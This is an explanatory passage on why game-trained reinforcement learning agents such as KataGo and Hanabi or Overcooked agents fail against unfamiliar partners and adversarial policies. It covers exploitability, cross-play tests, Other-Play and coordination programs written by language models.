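# How game-trained reinforcement learning agents fail against unfamiliar opponents and adversarial policies

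## How agents learn games, and what it means to exploit one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour so that actions that led to higher scores become more likely. Researchers have long used games to test this method because a game has fixed rules and a clear result, and a second copy of the program can play the opponent. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away (Plaat, 2026, *Learning to Play*).

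An agent that beats the best humans may still lose to an opponent that plays poorly by any ordinary standard. The best-studied case is KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained opponents that reliably beat KataGo but lose to amateurs. Describing such a failure precisely requires terms from game theory and machine learning.

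### Games, policies and training partners

A game consists of players, the policies available to each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of policies. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. It may be random, giving a probability for each action. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Go and chess are zero-sum, but a game in which either both players score or neither does is not.

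Reinforcement learning aims to maximize an agent's average return, which is the total reward it collects over one play of the game. In Go, the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the agent won or lost. Because this gives very little information about a game of hundreds of moves, Wu (2019), who introduced KataGo in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, also trained it to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board at the end.

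In independent reinforcement learning, several agents train at once, and each treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and many algorithms are no longer guaranteed to settle on a good policy. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) also found that the policies can overfit to the other agents present in training, an effect they measure with joint policy correlation.

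In self-play, an agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself. This is convenient because the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. However, training against only the current copy can cause overfitting, according to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

Under either arrangement, an agent learns only from the opponents and positions it meets in training. These, and how often it meets each, make up its training distribution. A neural network will output a move for any position, including one far outside that distribution, but it has never been trained on rewards that would correct its mistakes there.

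### Inside an AlphaZero-style agent

Most of the strong Go programs discussed here descend from AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero was trained separately for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Game programs since the 1950s have combined a search that looks ahead with an evaluation that scores the positions the search reaches. AlphaZero also combines the two, but it learns the evaluation from scratch.

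Its neural network takes in a board position and produces two outputs. The policy output, often called the policy network, gives each legal move a probability of being good. The value output, or value network, estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, which is in effect an estimate of the chance of winning.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. It builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts from the current position and walks down the tree. At every step it takes the move with the highest score, which in Wu's version is

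V + 1.1 × P × √N_total / (1 + N)

Here V is the average value of the positions examined so far beyond that move, P is the move's probability according to the policy network, N is the number of playouts that have gone through the move, and N_total is the number through all the moves available at that point. When a playout reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the estimate is included in the average for each move that led there. The first term favours moves that have worked out well, while the second favours moves that the policy network rates highly but the search has rarely tried.

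Look-ahead can correct the network's errors, but the second term makes the direction of the search depend on the network's probabilities. After 100 playouts from a position, an untried move has a bonus of 4.4 if the network gives it a probability of 0.4, but only 0.011 if the probability is 0.001. In the second case, the search may not try the move for a long time.

Training closes the loop. The agent plays both sides of a game, choosing each move by search, until the rules give a result z. Every position searched along the way can then serve as a training example. If s(a) is the share of the search that went to move a, p(a) the probability that the network gave it, and v the network's predicted result, training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

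(z − v)² − Σ s(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the prediction towards the game's result, the second pulls the policy towards the search's choices, and the last keeps the parameters small. Because search usually picks better moves than the raw network, imitating it improves the network, and the improved network then guides a better search. Starting from random play, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in all three games within 24 hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. Two years later, KataGo's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced about 4.2 million games.

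The loop can also miss good moves. Both programs mix random noise into the policy at the start of each search so that the search sometimes tries unexpected moves. Wu observed in informal tests that this was sometimes not enough, because a good move could look bad at its first evaluation, receive no further search and stay undiscovered. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of playouts on any such move during training.

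The amount of search a program does is usually measured in visits per move. Visits include search from earlier turns that still applies, whereas playouts count only new search. In an example from KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, 50 positions in the tree remain valid after the opponent's reply, so a limit of 200 visits allows 150 new ones. With a single visit, the program plays straight from its policy network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits for the versions of KataGo they attacked.

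### Best response, equilibrium and exploitability

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show what it means to exploit a policy. Let a win pay 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and suppose that a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. This is how the player fares against an opponent who never varies:

| Opponent always plays | Player wins | Player loses | Average per round |
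|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% (with paper) | 25% (with scissors) | 0 |
| Paper | 25% (with scissors) | 50% (with rock) | −0.25 |
| Scissors | 50% (with rock) | 25% (with paper) | +0.25 |

The best response to a fixed policy is the policy that earns the most against it. Against this player, that means always playing paper. Mixing in other moves cannot do better, because a mixture's result is a weighted average of the three rows.

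If the player instead chooses each move a third of the time, every row becomes zero, and so does every mixture of rows, so uniform play loses nothing on average to any opponent. When both players play uniformly, neither can gain by changing policy alone. A set of policies with this property is a Nash equilibrium, and uniform play by both players is the only one in rock-paper-scissors. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's expected payoff at equilibrium is called the value of the game, which is 0 here. An equilibrium policy guarantees at least that expected payoff whatever the opponent does. However, uniform play also wins nothing on average against the rock-heavy player, whom constant paper beats.

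Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of the guarantee. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from this difference for a policy π:

exploitability of π = value of the game − v(π, b(π))

where b(π) is the best response to π and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against it. For the rock-heavy player this is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, and for the uniform player it is 0. When a paper reports one figure for a pair of policies, conventions differ. Timbers and colleagues average over the two seats, as does *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026), while the definition in *DiffFP* (2025), a paper on learning behaviour through repeated play, adds the seats together. Two rock-heavy players thus score 0.25 by one convention and 0.5 by the other.

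A best response can itself be a poor policy. Constant paper loses every round to constant scissors, so its exploitability is 1, four times that of the rock-heavy player it beats. A weakness can also be completely absent from match results. The rock-heavy player breaks even against a copy of itself and against constant rock, and it beats constant scissors, so its weakness shows only against paper.

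Timbers and colleagues found a similarly hidden weakness in an agent that played Leduc poker, a miniature form of poker common in research. They trained the agent for 100,000 games with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It lost about 0.72 per game against a policy close to equilibrium, but a best response, averaged over both seats, would have won 2.39 per game from it. That is slightly more than the 2.37 that a best response would win from a player who acts at random.

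Finding an exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible for Go, with its roughly 10^170 decision points. But once one player's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary single-agent problem, so we can use reinforcement learning to search for a strong response. The learned opponent's winnings are a lower bound on the fixed policy's true exploitability, since a better opponent might win more.

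An exploitability score alone is not very informative in a game that one either wins or loses. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one fatal line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the best response beats both every time. They propose also measuring how much training it takes to find the winning policy. Wang and colleagues likewise track how much compute their attacks use. They reason that KataGo must have weak spots, because perfect play in such a complex game is out of reach. The open question is how much compute an attacker needs to find them.

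The type of game also matters, so evidence from one type does not automatically carry over to another. In Go, both players see the whole board, while in poker each sees only part of the state. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* that AlphaZero-style search cannot minimise exploitability in games like poker.

### Testing an agent against strangers

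The meaning of "robust" depends on the opponent. The mildest test pairs an agent with one from a separate run of the same training method, so the two differ only through chance variation between runs. Researchers call this cross-play. An agent that fails this test has learned the habits of its own training partners rather than how to play the game.

An opponent with a different style of play is a harder test. It might be a human, a hand-written program, or an agent trained with another algorithm or different rewards. Such an opponent tries to play well in general rather than to beat a particular agent. Opponents used only for testing, including agents from separate training runs, are called held-out opponents.

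An adversarial policy is trained to beat one particular agent, called the victim. The attacker freezes the victim and trains a second agent against it. The adversarial policy makes only legal moves and, like a policy of always playing paper in rock-paper-scissors, does not have to play well against anyone else. It is an approximate best response to the victim, so it probes the victim's worst case, whereas milder tests measure average performance against the opponents the tester chose. Good results against twenty varied opponents are evidence of skill, but they are weak evidence that the agent would do well against an opponent trained to exploit its mistakes.

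Lanctot and colleagues write of wanting policies that "work well in any context", but "context" has two easily confused meanings, the opponent and the way the game is presented. A policy is context-invariant across opponents if it plays equally well against all of them. Presentation can also affect how a player behaves. Renaming or reordering the moves of rock-paper-scissors leaves the game the same, but a player who habitually picks the first option on the list will play differently if the order changes.

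Go is an example of invariance across presentations because its rules stay the same when the board is rotated or reflected, which gives every position eight equivalent views. A neural network does not automatically evaluate all eight the same way. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, trained on all of them, and KataGo averages its policy over a sample of rotated and reflected boards at the start of a search. This makes the program's play more consistent across the views, but it does not protect against an opponent who steers the game towards positions that the network evaluates wrongly in every orientation.

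### The rules of Go that the attacks use

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole chain is captured and removed from the board. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move. Chains can take any shape, including a closed ring around other stones, and every chain needs at least one liberty to stay on the board. The superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

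A group of stones is alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence, and dead if its owner cannot save it. The standard way to live is to enclose two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture the group, but a stone placed in one has no liberties and cannot stay there while the other is open. Players usually don't capture dead stones, because the outcome is clear to both sides.

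A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then counts the points their stones occupy plus the empty points only their stones surround. White adds a few points, called komi, to make up for moving second.

Human Go players normally agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting the score. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a short and exact version favoured by programmers, omit this step. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* gives an example on a six-point board, where Black wins by 3 if the lone white stone stays and by 6 if the players agree that it is dead.

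Wang and colleagues tested KataGo under a slightly modified form of these rules, which were among those it had trained on. Their version removes enemy stones inside the most secure territory, which is bounded by what KataGo's published rules call pass-alive groups. The opponent could not capture these groups even with unlimited moves in a row. Everywhere else, stones left on the board count toward the score. A player who passes before capturing the dead enemy stones in a large but less secure area can therefore lose a game that two humans would have scored as a comfortable win for that player.

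## Agents that play well only with the partners they trained with

The training runs behind a cross-play test often differ only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as a network's starting weights. Every run may produce a team that plays well. A pair with one agent from each of two such teams scores almost as high as the original teams in some games and close to zero in others.

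### Joint policy correlation

Lanctot and colleagues turned this test into a measurement in 2017. They ran one experiment D times with different seeds, each time training a first player and a second player together by independent reinforcement learning. They then paired every first player with every second player, had each pair play 100 episodes, and recorded the average rewards in a D-by-D matrix.

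The diagonal of the matrix contains the pairs that trained together, and all the other cells contain pairs of strangers. Five runs, for example, give 5 pairs of partners and 20 pairs of strangers. The proportional loss is the share of the reward that disappears when strangers play:

loss = (average of the diagonal − average of the other cells) / average of the diagonal

The main test was a game of laser tag on a grid. An agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. It earns a point when its beam has hit the other agent twice, which sends the other agent back to a starting point. On the smallest map, pairs that trained together averaged 30.44 and strangers averaged 20.03, so the loss was (30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44, or 34.2%. The loss was larger on two bigger maps and almost absent in two other games:

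| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The 62.5% is the published figure, although the two averages beside it work out to 60.7%.)

In gathering, agents collect apples that grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfinding, both agents get a point once both have reached their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues presume that the loss from pairing separately trained agents vanishes in these games because neither requires coordination. An agent can pick apples or walk to its goal in much the same way whoever else is on the map, whereas in laser tag the best place to go and the best direction to aim depend on what the other agent does. Separate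 training therefore does little harm unless good play depends on predicting the other player.

Differences in quality between runs cannot explain the loss. If each policy added a fixed amount to the total reward regardless of its partner, the diagonal and the other cells would have the same average, because every policy has equal weight in both. The measure therefore captures only the part of the reward that depends on which policies are paired.

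The loss also grew with the size of the map, which Lanctot and colleagues link to how little of a large map an agent can see. An agent that cannot see the other agent has to act on expectations it formed with a single partner. But size and visibility changed together across the three maps, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Each cell in the matrix adds the two players' rewards together, and a tag gives one agent a point without taking any from the other. The fall from 20.15 to 5.71 on the largest map therefore means that the two agents made far fewer tags in total, not that one beat the other. In a zero-sum game, the two rewards would cancel and every cell would be zero. For games where the players have different roles, Lanctot and colleagues keep a separate table and calculate a separate loss for each player.

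### How two good teams become incompatible

The loss depends on how the agents trained, since training against mixtures of policies reduced it on all three laser tag maps. A much smaller game shows how ordinary training can cause this loss. Two people walk towards each other in a corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. If both step left or both step right, they pass and each gets 1 point. Otherwise they collide and get nothing.

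| | Second player steps left | Second player steps right |
|---|---|---|
| First player steps left | 1 each | 0 each |
| First player steps right | 0 each | 1 each |

Suppose the second player happens to step left 52% of the time when training starts. The first player then gets an average reward of 0.52 for stepping left and 0.48 for stepping right, so reinforcement learning makes it step left more often. This in turn raises the second player's average reward for stepping left. The small initial lean grows until both players always step left. In another run, the second player starts at 48%, and the same process ends with both players always stepping right.

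Both teams now have a perfect score, and both are in a Nash equilibrium, since a player who changed sides alone would cause a collision. But if the first player from run 1 meets the second player from run 2, one steps left, the other steps right, and they collide every time. The average reward per player is:

| | Second player from run 1 | Second player from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player from run 1 | 1 | 0 |
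| First player from run 2 | 0 | 1 |

The loss is (1 − 0) / 1, or 100%, even though no player shows a flaw when paired with its own partner. If many runs were split evenly between left and right, about half of the pairs of strangers would match by chance, and the loss would be about 50%.

Always stepping left is a convention. The philosopher David Lewis defined the term in 1969, and *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) applies his definition to trained agents. A convention is a regular way of behaving, such as driving on the right, that settles a coordination problem with several possible solutions and persists because everyone does best by following it. People could hardly cooperate without conventions, but in self-play the agents in each training run develop their own, and nothing in the reward favours a convention that an unfamiliar partner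 could guess.

### Hanabi and the Other-Play method

Zero-shot coordination is the task of working with a new partner without any practice games together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, framed it as a problem for designers, who must choose a training method. Several teams of engineers build agents separately, and they may agree beforehand on the method but not on the strategies it produces.

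In one example, two players each pull one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play that maximizes the team's score settles on one of the nine and never on the tenth. A separately trained agent has no information about which of the nine its partner learned to pull, so two such agents match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 every time if both pulled the tenth lever.

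Other-Play changes the training objective so that the distinctive lever wins. If J is the expected reward of a pair of policies, the two methods differ as follows:

self-play: maximise J(π₁, π₂)

Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

A relabelling swaps names without changing the rules or payoffs. In the lever game, it shuffles the nine equal levers. A policy of always pulling lever 3 is now paired with a partner that might pull any of the nine, so it averages 0.11 in training as well. The shuffle doesn't affect the 0.9 lever, so a policy of always pulling that one still earns 0.9. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, as long as the players share no labels for the symmetric options.

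They tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The team builds five stacks, one per colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a hint to identify all the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three wrong plays end the game. Because hints are scarce, strong teams give them extra meanings. For example, a hint about a red card might, by convention, mean that the partner should play their newest card.

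The colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled them separately for each agent during training. They started from SAD, the best reinforcement learning method for the game at the time, and trained twelve agents per variant, with three seeds for each of four network designs. In some variants, the agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

| Training method | With own partner | With strangers | Loss |
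|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 89% |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 36% |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 | 27% |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 8% |

The four methods score almost the same in self-play, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. In one pair of plain SAD agents, the first hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Other-Play rules out codes that treat one colour differently from another, but it still permits a code in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card", which one Other-Play agent used. The prediction task raised cross-play scores slightly more than Other-Play alone did, even though it involves no symmetry. Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents relying more on what the hints literally reveal.

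The researchers also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. Teams with the Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games, while teams with the self-play agent averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85%. The Other-Play agent got the higher score on 15 of the 20 card decks. The sample is small, and the researchers call the result preliminary. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. It scored less than half as much with people, so playing well with agents trained by the same method does not guarantee playing well with other partners.

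### Cooking with people

The video game Overcooked poses a more physical problem than Hanabi, which is largely a game of hidden messages. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen and get in each other's way. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, then plate the soup and deliver it for 20 points. Both can see the whole kitchen.

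Carroll and colleagues argue that wrong expectations about the other player hurt an agent in cooperative games but not in competitive ones. In a zero-sum game, an agent that plans for the worst can only gain when its opponent makes a mistake. In their example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. In a cooperative game, the agent plans around a partner who plays optimally. When the partner does something else, the agent expects 8 points and gets 1.

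To test this, the researchers trained some agents by self-play, some in populations of three, and others with a model of a human player. They made the model by behaviour cloning, which means training a network to copy recorded human moves. When paired with a second human model, built from separate recordings, the self-play agents did far worse than they had with copies of themselves. The agents trained with a human model did much better, even though that model was crude and used only about 16 recorded games per kitchen.

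Sixty people recruited online played with the agents. The agents trained with a human model scored higher than both the self-play and the population-trained agents in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the better of those two in the remaining kitchens. The difference was smaller than in simulation, possibly because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers had removed 41 games from this analysis, many of them with players who seemed to be testing the agent rather than cooking. With those games restored, the advantage over the population-trained agents remained clear (p < 0.01), but the advantage over the self-play agents fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

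As in the corridor game, self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen expected everyone to move in the same direction at any given stage of the task, and they kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the agents used only one and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that an agent can become a better partner for people without training on recordings of human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents by self-play with different random seeds and keeps frozen copies of each from the beginning, middle and end of training. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole pool. In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soups than teams with any other type, including agents trained with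 a human model, and the participants preferred it as a partner.

The most informative result comes from a version of the pool that kept only the fully trained partners. It still had 32 seeds, and so the same variety of conventions, but it had no beginners. This is how many soups the resulting agents delivered per episode:

| Partner at test time | Full pool | Fully trained partners only |
|---|---|---|
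| Human model | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

Training with 32 partners with different habits was thus not enough, because the agent also needed partners who were slow and made mistakes. Strouse and colleagues observed that people in their study rarely moved, which an agent trained only with experts almost never encounters.

Even a pool of partners that includes beginners has gaps, because all its members were learning to maximise the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so every partner in the pool makes it. A person who dislikes onions may start a tomato soup instead, and the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils that plan. The conflict comes from a preference that the reward does not measure rather than from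 a difference in conventions.

### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar positions

A natural objection to much of this evidence is that the agents are skilled and fail with strangers only because the players have chosen different equilibria. A team that scores 24 out of 25 in Hanabi plays very well, but the game has several equilibria, and a new partner may have learned another one. A skilled British driver might struggle on a French road for a similar reason. On this view, cross-play measures a problem of equilibrium selection, which more skill would not solve.

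The objection fits the corridor and lever examples exactly. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested whether it applies to Overcooked. They distinguish three reasons why agents that did not train together may fail: one or both may play badly even with their own training partner, their conventions may be incompatible, or both may have sound strategies that break down in positions they never saw in training.

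A toy game isolates the last of these. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, and Bob has to name the animal from the bulb. They don't need to agree on a button beforehand, because whether the bulb is odd or even always identifies the animal. But agents trained in self-play failed with partners they hadn't trained with. Each Alice had come to favour one button, so her Bob had learned about its two bulbs and nothing about the rest. A Bob who trained with an Alice pressing buttons at random named the animal correctly with every partner.

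Gessler and colleagues then applied the same idea to the original Overcooked kitchens. They ran ten agents in cross-play, saved every tenth position, and used these as starting positions for further training. Each agent still trained only with itself, so agents from different runs could not agree on a convention. If clashing conventions were the only problem, the new starting positions should have made little difference.

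| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | Ordinary self-play: stranger | Added positions: own partner | Added positions: stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

The added positions made a large difference. In Forced Coordination the gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners almost closed, and no pair failed completely in Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the trouble in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar positions. That is a little too strong for Coordination Ring, the kitchen with two equally good directions of travel, where 71 of the original 118 points of difference remained. Scores with the agents' own partners also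 rose there, from 214 to 269, so the ordinary agents had not been playing as well as they could. The added positions came from games among the same ten agents that later tested one another, so the agents had a preview of their test partners' play that they would not have with real strangers.

The 2025 results change how to interpret the earlier studies with people. Carroll and colleagues thought it unlikely that a human model helps merely because it leads the agent into more varied positions, but these results make that explanation much more plausible. They also explain why beginners were so valuable in the training pool, since a clumsy partner creates positions that two experts never reach. The laser tag matrix cannot separate the two causes.

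Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens to test agents where conventions do matter. In OvercookedV2, cooks see only their surroundings, and in some kitchens only one of them can see which recipe the customer wants. Self-play agents invent private signals, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one kitchen the informed cook can instead press a button that shows the recipe to both, for a small points penalty. Like the 0.9 lever, the button is slightly worse for partners with a private code and much better for strangers. Self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners in this kitchen and −55 with strangers, because wrong dishes and button presses lose points. Training from added positions raised the score with strangers only to −17. The objection is largely correct in this kitchen, and the failure comes from incompatible codes.

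### Zero-shot coordination in 2026

*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the usual test, cross-play between seeds, is too easy, since two companies using the same method would write their own code, with many small technical differences. The researchers trained Other-Play agents for Yokai, another cooperative card game with hidden information, using 22 variations of the code. Eleven of these produced competent players. Separately trained agents averaged 4.89 points when paired within the same variation and 4.85 when paired across variations, which is no meaningful difference. For this method and this game, then, cross-play between seeds is a fair substitute for cross-play between independently written versions of the code.

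An agent can also overfit to the environment it trained in. Most Overcooked methods train a separate agent for each kitchen. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) tested such agents in 100 new kitchens, where they failed. An agent trained with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens did better. It also beat the single-kitchen agents on average in the five original kitchens, though it had trained in none of them.

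The largest recent gains have come from a different direction. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, gave large language models a description of a game and asked them to write a policy as an ordinary computer program. The model had two hours to test its program by having it play with copies of itself, and to revise it. Its instructions were to produce a player that would work well with independently written partners. Once the games began, the program ran without the model. The scores below compare the programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 with the earlier methods in three OvercookedV2 kitchens, giving the score with the agent's own partner first and the score with strangers second:

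| Method | Recipe button | Trial and error | Learning by watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 194 / −30 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with added positions | 156 / −17 | 137 / −12 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 175 / −11 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 95 / 23 | 22 / 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 / 134 | 231 / 218 | 200 / 196 |

In the second kitchen, no fixed convention can work with every stranger, so the cooks have to try something, see whether the delivery succeeds, and build a shared code as they go. The programs did this with varying success. Programs written by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 with their own partners and 120 with strangers. Programs written by models from different companies also worked together.

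GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six OvercookedV2 kitchens when asked, yet its programs beat every earlier method in cross-play. Models also succeeded in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues designed, so their success probably doesn't depend on having read about the kitchens. Broader shared knowledge probably does help, because the models learned from much the same human writing and may find the same solutions natural, as two people from one culture would. But it has not always been enough. Chirra and colleagues recount that in earlier work, older models, which wrote their policies in one attempt, failed even in simple tasks. Researchers still use such tasks as tests. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses a version of Hanabi that is small enough to fit in a payoff table and has a safe fallback plus two mirror-image conventions with equal payoffs.

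Results in full Hanabi are more mixed. Chirra and colleagues paired agents with two kinds of human-like partner: bots that had learned from records of human games, and a bot that Hanabi players built to follow a popular written set of conventions. In this evaluation, a team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Agent | Own partner | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Bot with written conventions |
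|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reinforcement learning | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| The same, with more randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |

In the second row, extra randomness during training brought all the runs to compatible strategies, so cross-play between seeds became practically perfect. The same agents did badly with the human-like bots because they had settled on a convention that people do not use. Off-belief learning (the third row) trains agents to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which discourages private codes. These agents do much better with the bots trained on human games, but they cannot follow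 conventions they have not been given. *The Convention Gap* (2026) likewise concludes from earlier Hanabi research that scores between AI agents need not predict how well they cooperate with people.

The written programs were weaker than the trained networks in the first two columns. Chirra and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a network in self-play, which gave it skill, and rewarded it for matching the moves of a program that followed conventions taken from written text. The combined agents scored about 24 with their own partners and with partners from other seeds, and between 21 and 22 with both kinds of human-like bot.

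Another experiment, by Chirra and colleagues, bears on the objection about equilibria. They kept the models and the time limit the same and changed the goal. In some runs the goal was to maximise the program's score with its own partner, and in others its score with strangers. When the goal was to score well with the program's own partner, more capable models did so, but the gap between their scores with partners and with strangers was also wider. When the goal was to score well with strangers, more capable models did better with strangers. Greater skill can therefore make an agent better at playing with strangers or more specialised to its own partner, depending on the goal its designers set.

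Agents can fail in cross-play even when each plays well, because they may have settled on different conventions. But most of the loss in the original Overcooked kitchens came from positions the agents had not learned to handle. Even where conventions do clash, the training objective is part of the cause, because self-play does not reward agents for choosing the option that an unfamiliar partner could work out.

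Two-player zero-sum games have no equilibrium selection problem, so players don't need a shared convention. If two separate training runs each reached an exact equilibrium, a player from one run and a player from the other would also be in equilibrium, and each would get the value of the game. A Go program that loses badly to an unfamiliar opponent must therefore have a weakness in its own play.

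## What competitive self-play leaves untested

In competitive self-play, an agent earns reward for beating copies of itself. A weakness that those copies rarely expose barely reduces the agent's reward, so training does almost nothing to correct it.

### Average and worst-case return

Let d(o) be the share of training games that an agent plays against opponent o, and let v(π, o) be what policy π earns on average against that opponent. Training pushes up

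average return = Σ d(o) v(π, o)

An opponent who wants only to beat this one agent can hold it to

worst-case return = the minimum of v(π, o) over all opponents o = v(π, b(π))

where b(π) is again the best response. An opponent that never appears in training has d(o) = 0 and drops out of the first formula, however badly the agent would play against it. The second formula, on which exploitability is based, covers every opponent who plays legally.

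An agent's average performance is undefined until someone chooses the opponents. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the right mix of opponents may be impractical to identify or may not exist, and that researchers therefore usually aim for low exploitability. In self-play, the mix defaults to whatever copies of the agent the training run produces.

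The same reasoning applies to lines of play. Suppose a program always loses in one line, which comes up in 1 of every 100,000 self-play games. Learning to win those games would raise its average win rate by 0.001 percentage points. But an opponent who can force the line from the opening wins every game, so the program's worst-case win rate is 0%.

Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss this. A match of 10,000 games against similar opponents has about a one in ten chance of containing the line at all, and the standard error of the measured win rate is about 0.5 percentage points, 500 times the size of the effect. Training includes more games but would still provide few examples. The 4.2 million games of KataGo's main run in 2019 would contain such a line about 42 times. From those 42 games, the network would have to learn what distinguishes these positions from millions of similar ones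 where its usual move is fine.

### The case for expecting robustness

The example assumes that the line stays rare, but self-play can make it common because the opponent, a copy of the agent, is also learning. If the copy discovers that the line wins, it will play the line more often, and the defending side will then lose often enough to learn a reply. Wang and colleagues therefore expected KataGo to be hard to attack, since self-play tends to repair any weakness that is easy to find.

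Self-play corrects a weakness only if the attacking copy of the agent finds the line of play that exploits it. In an AlphaZero-style program, one network evaluates positions for both sides. If the network wrongly rates that line as safe for the defender, it also rates it as bad for the attacker, so the search steers away from the line and the error isn't exposed.

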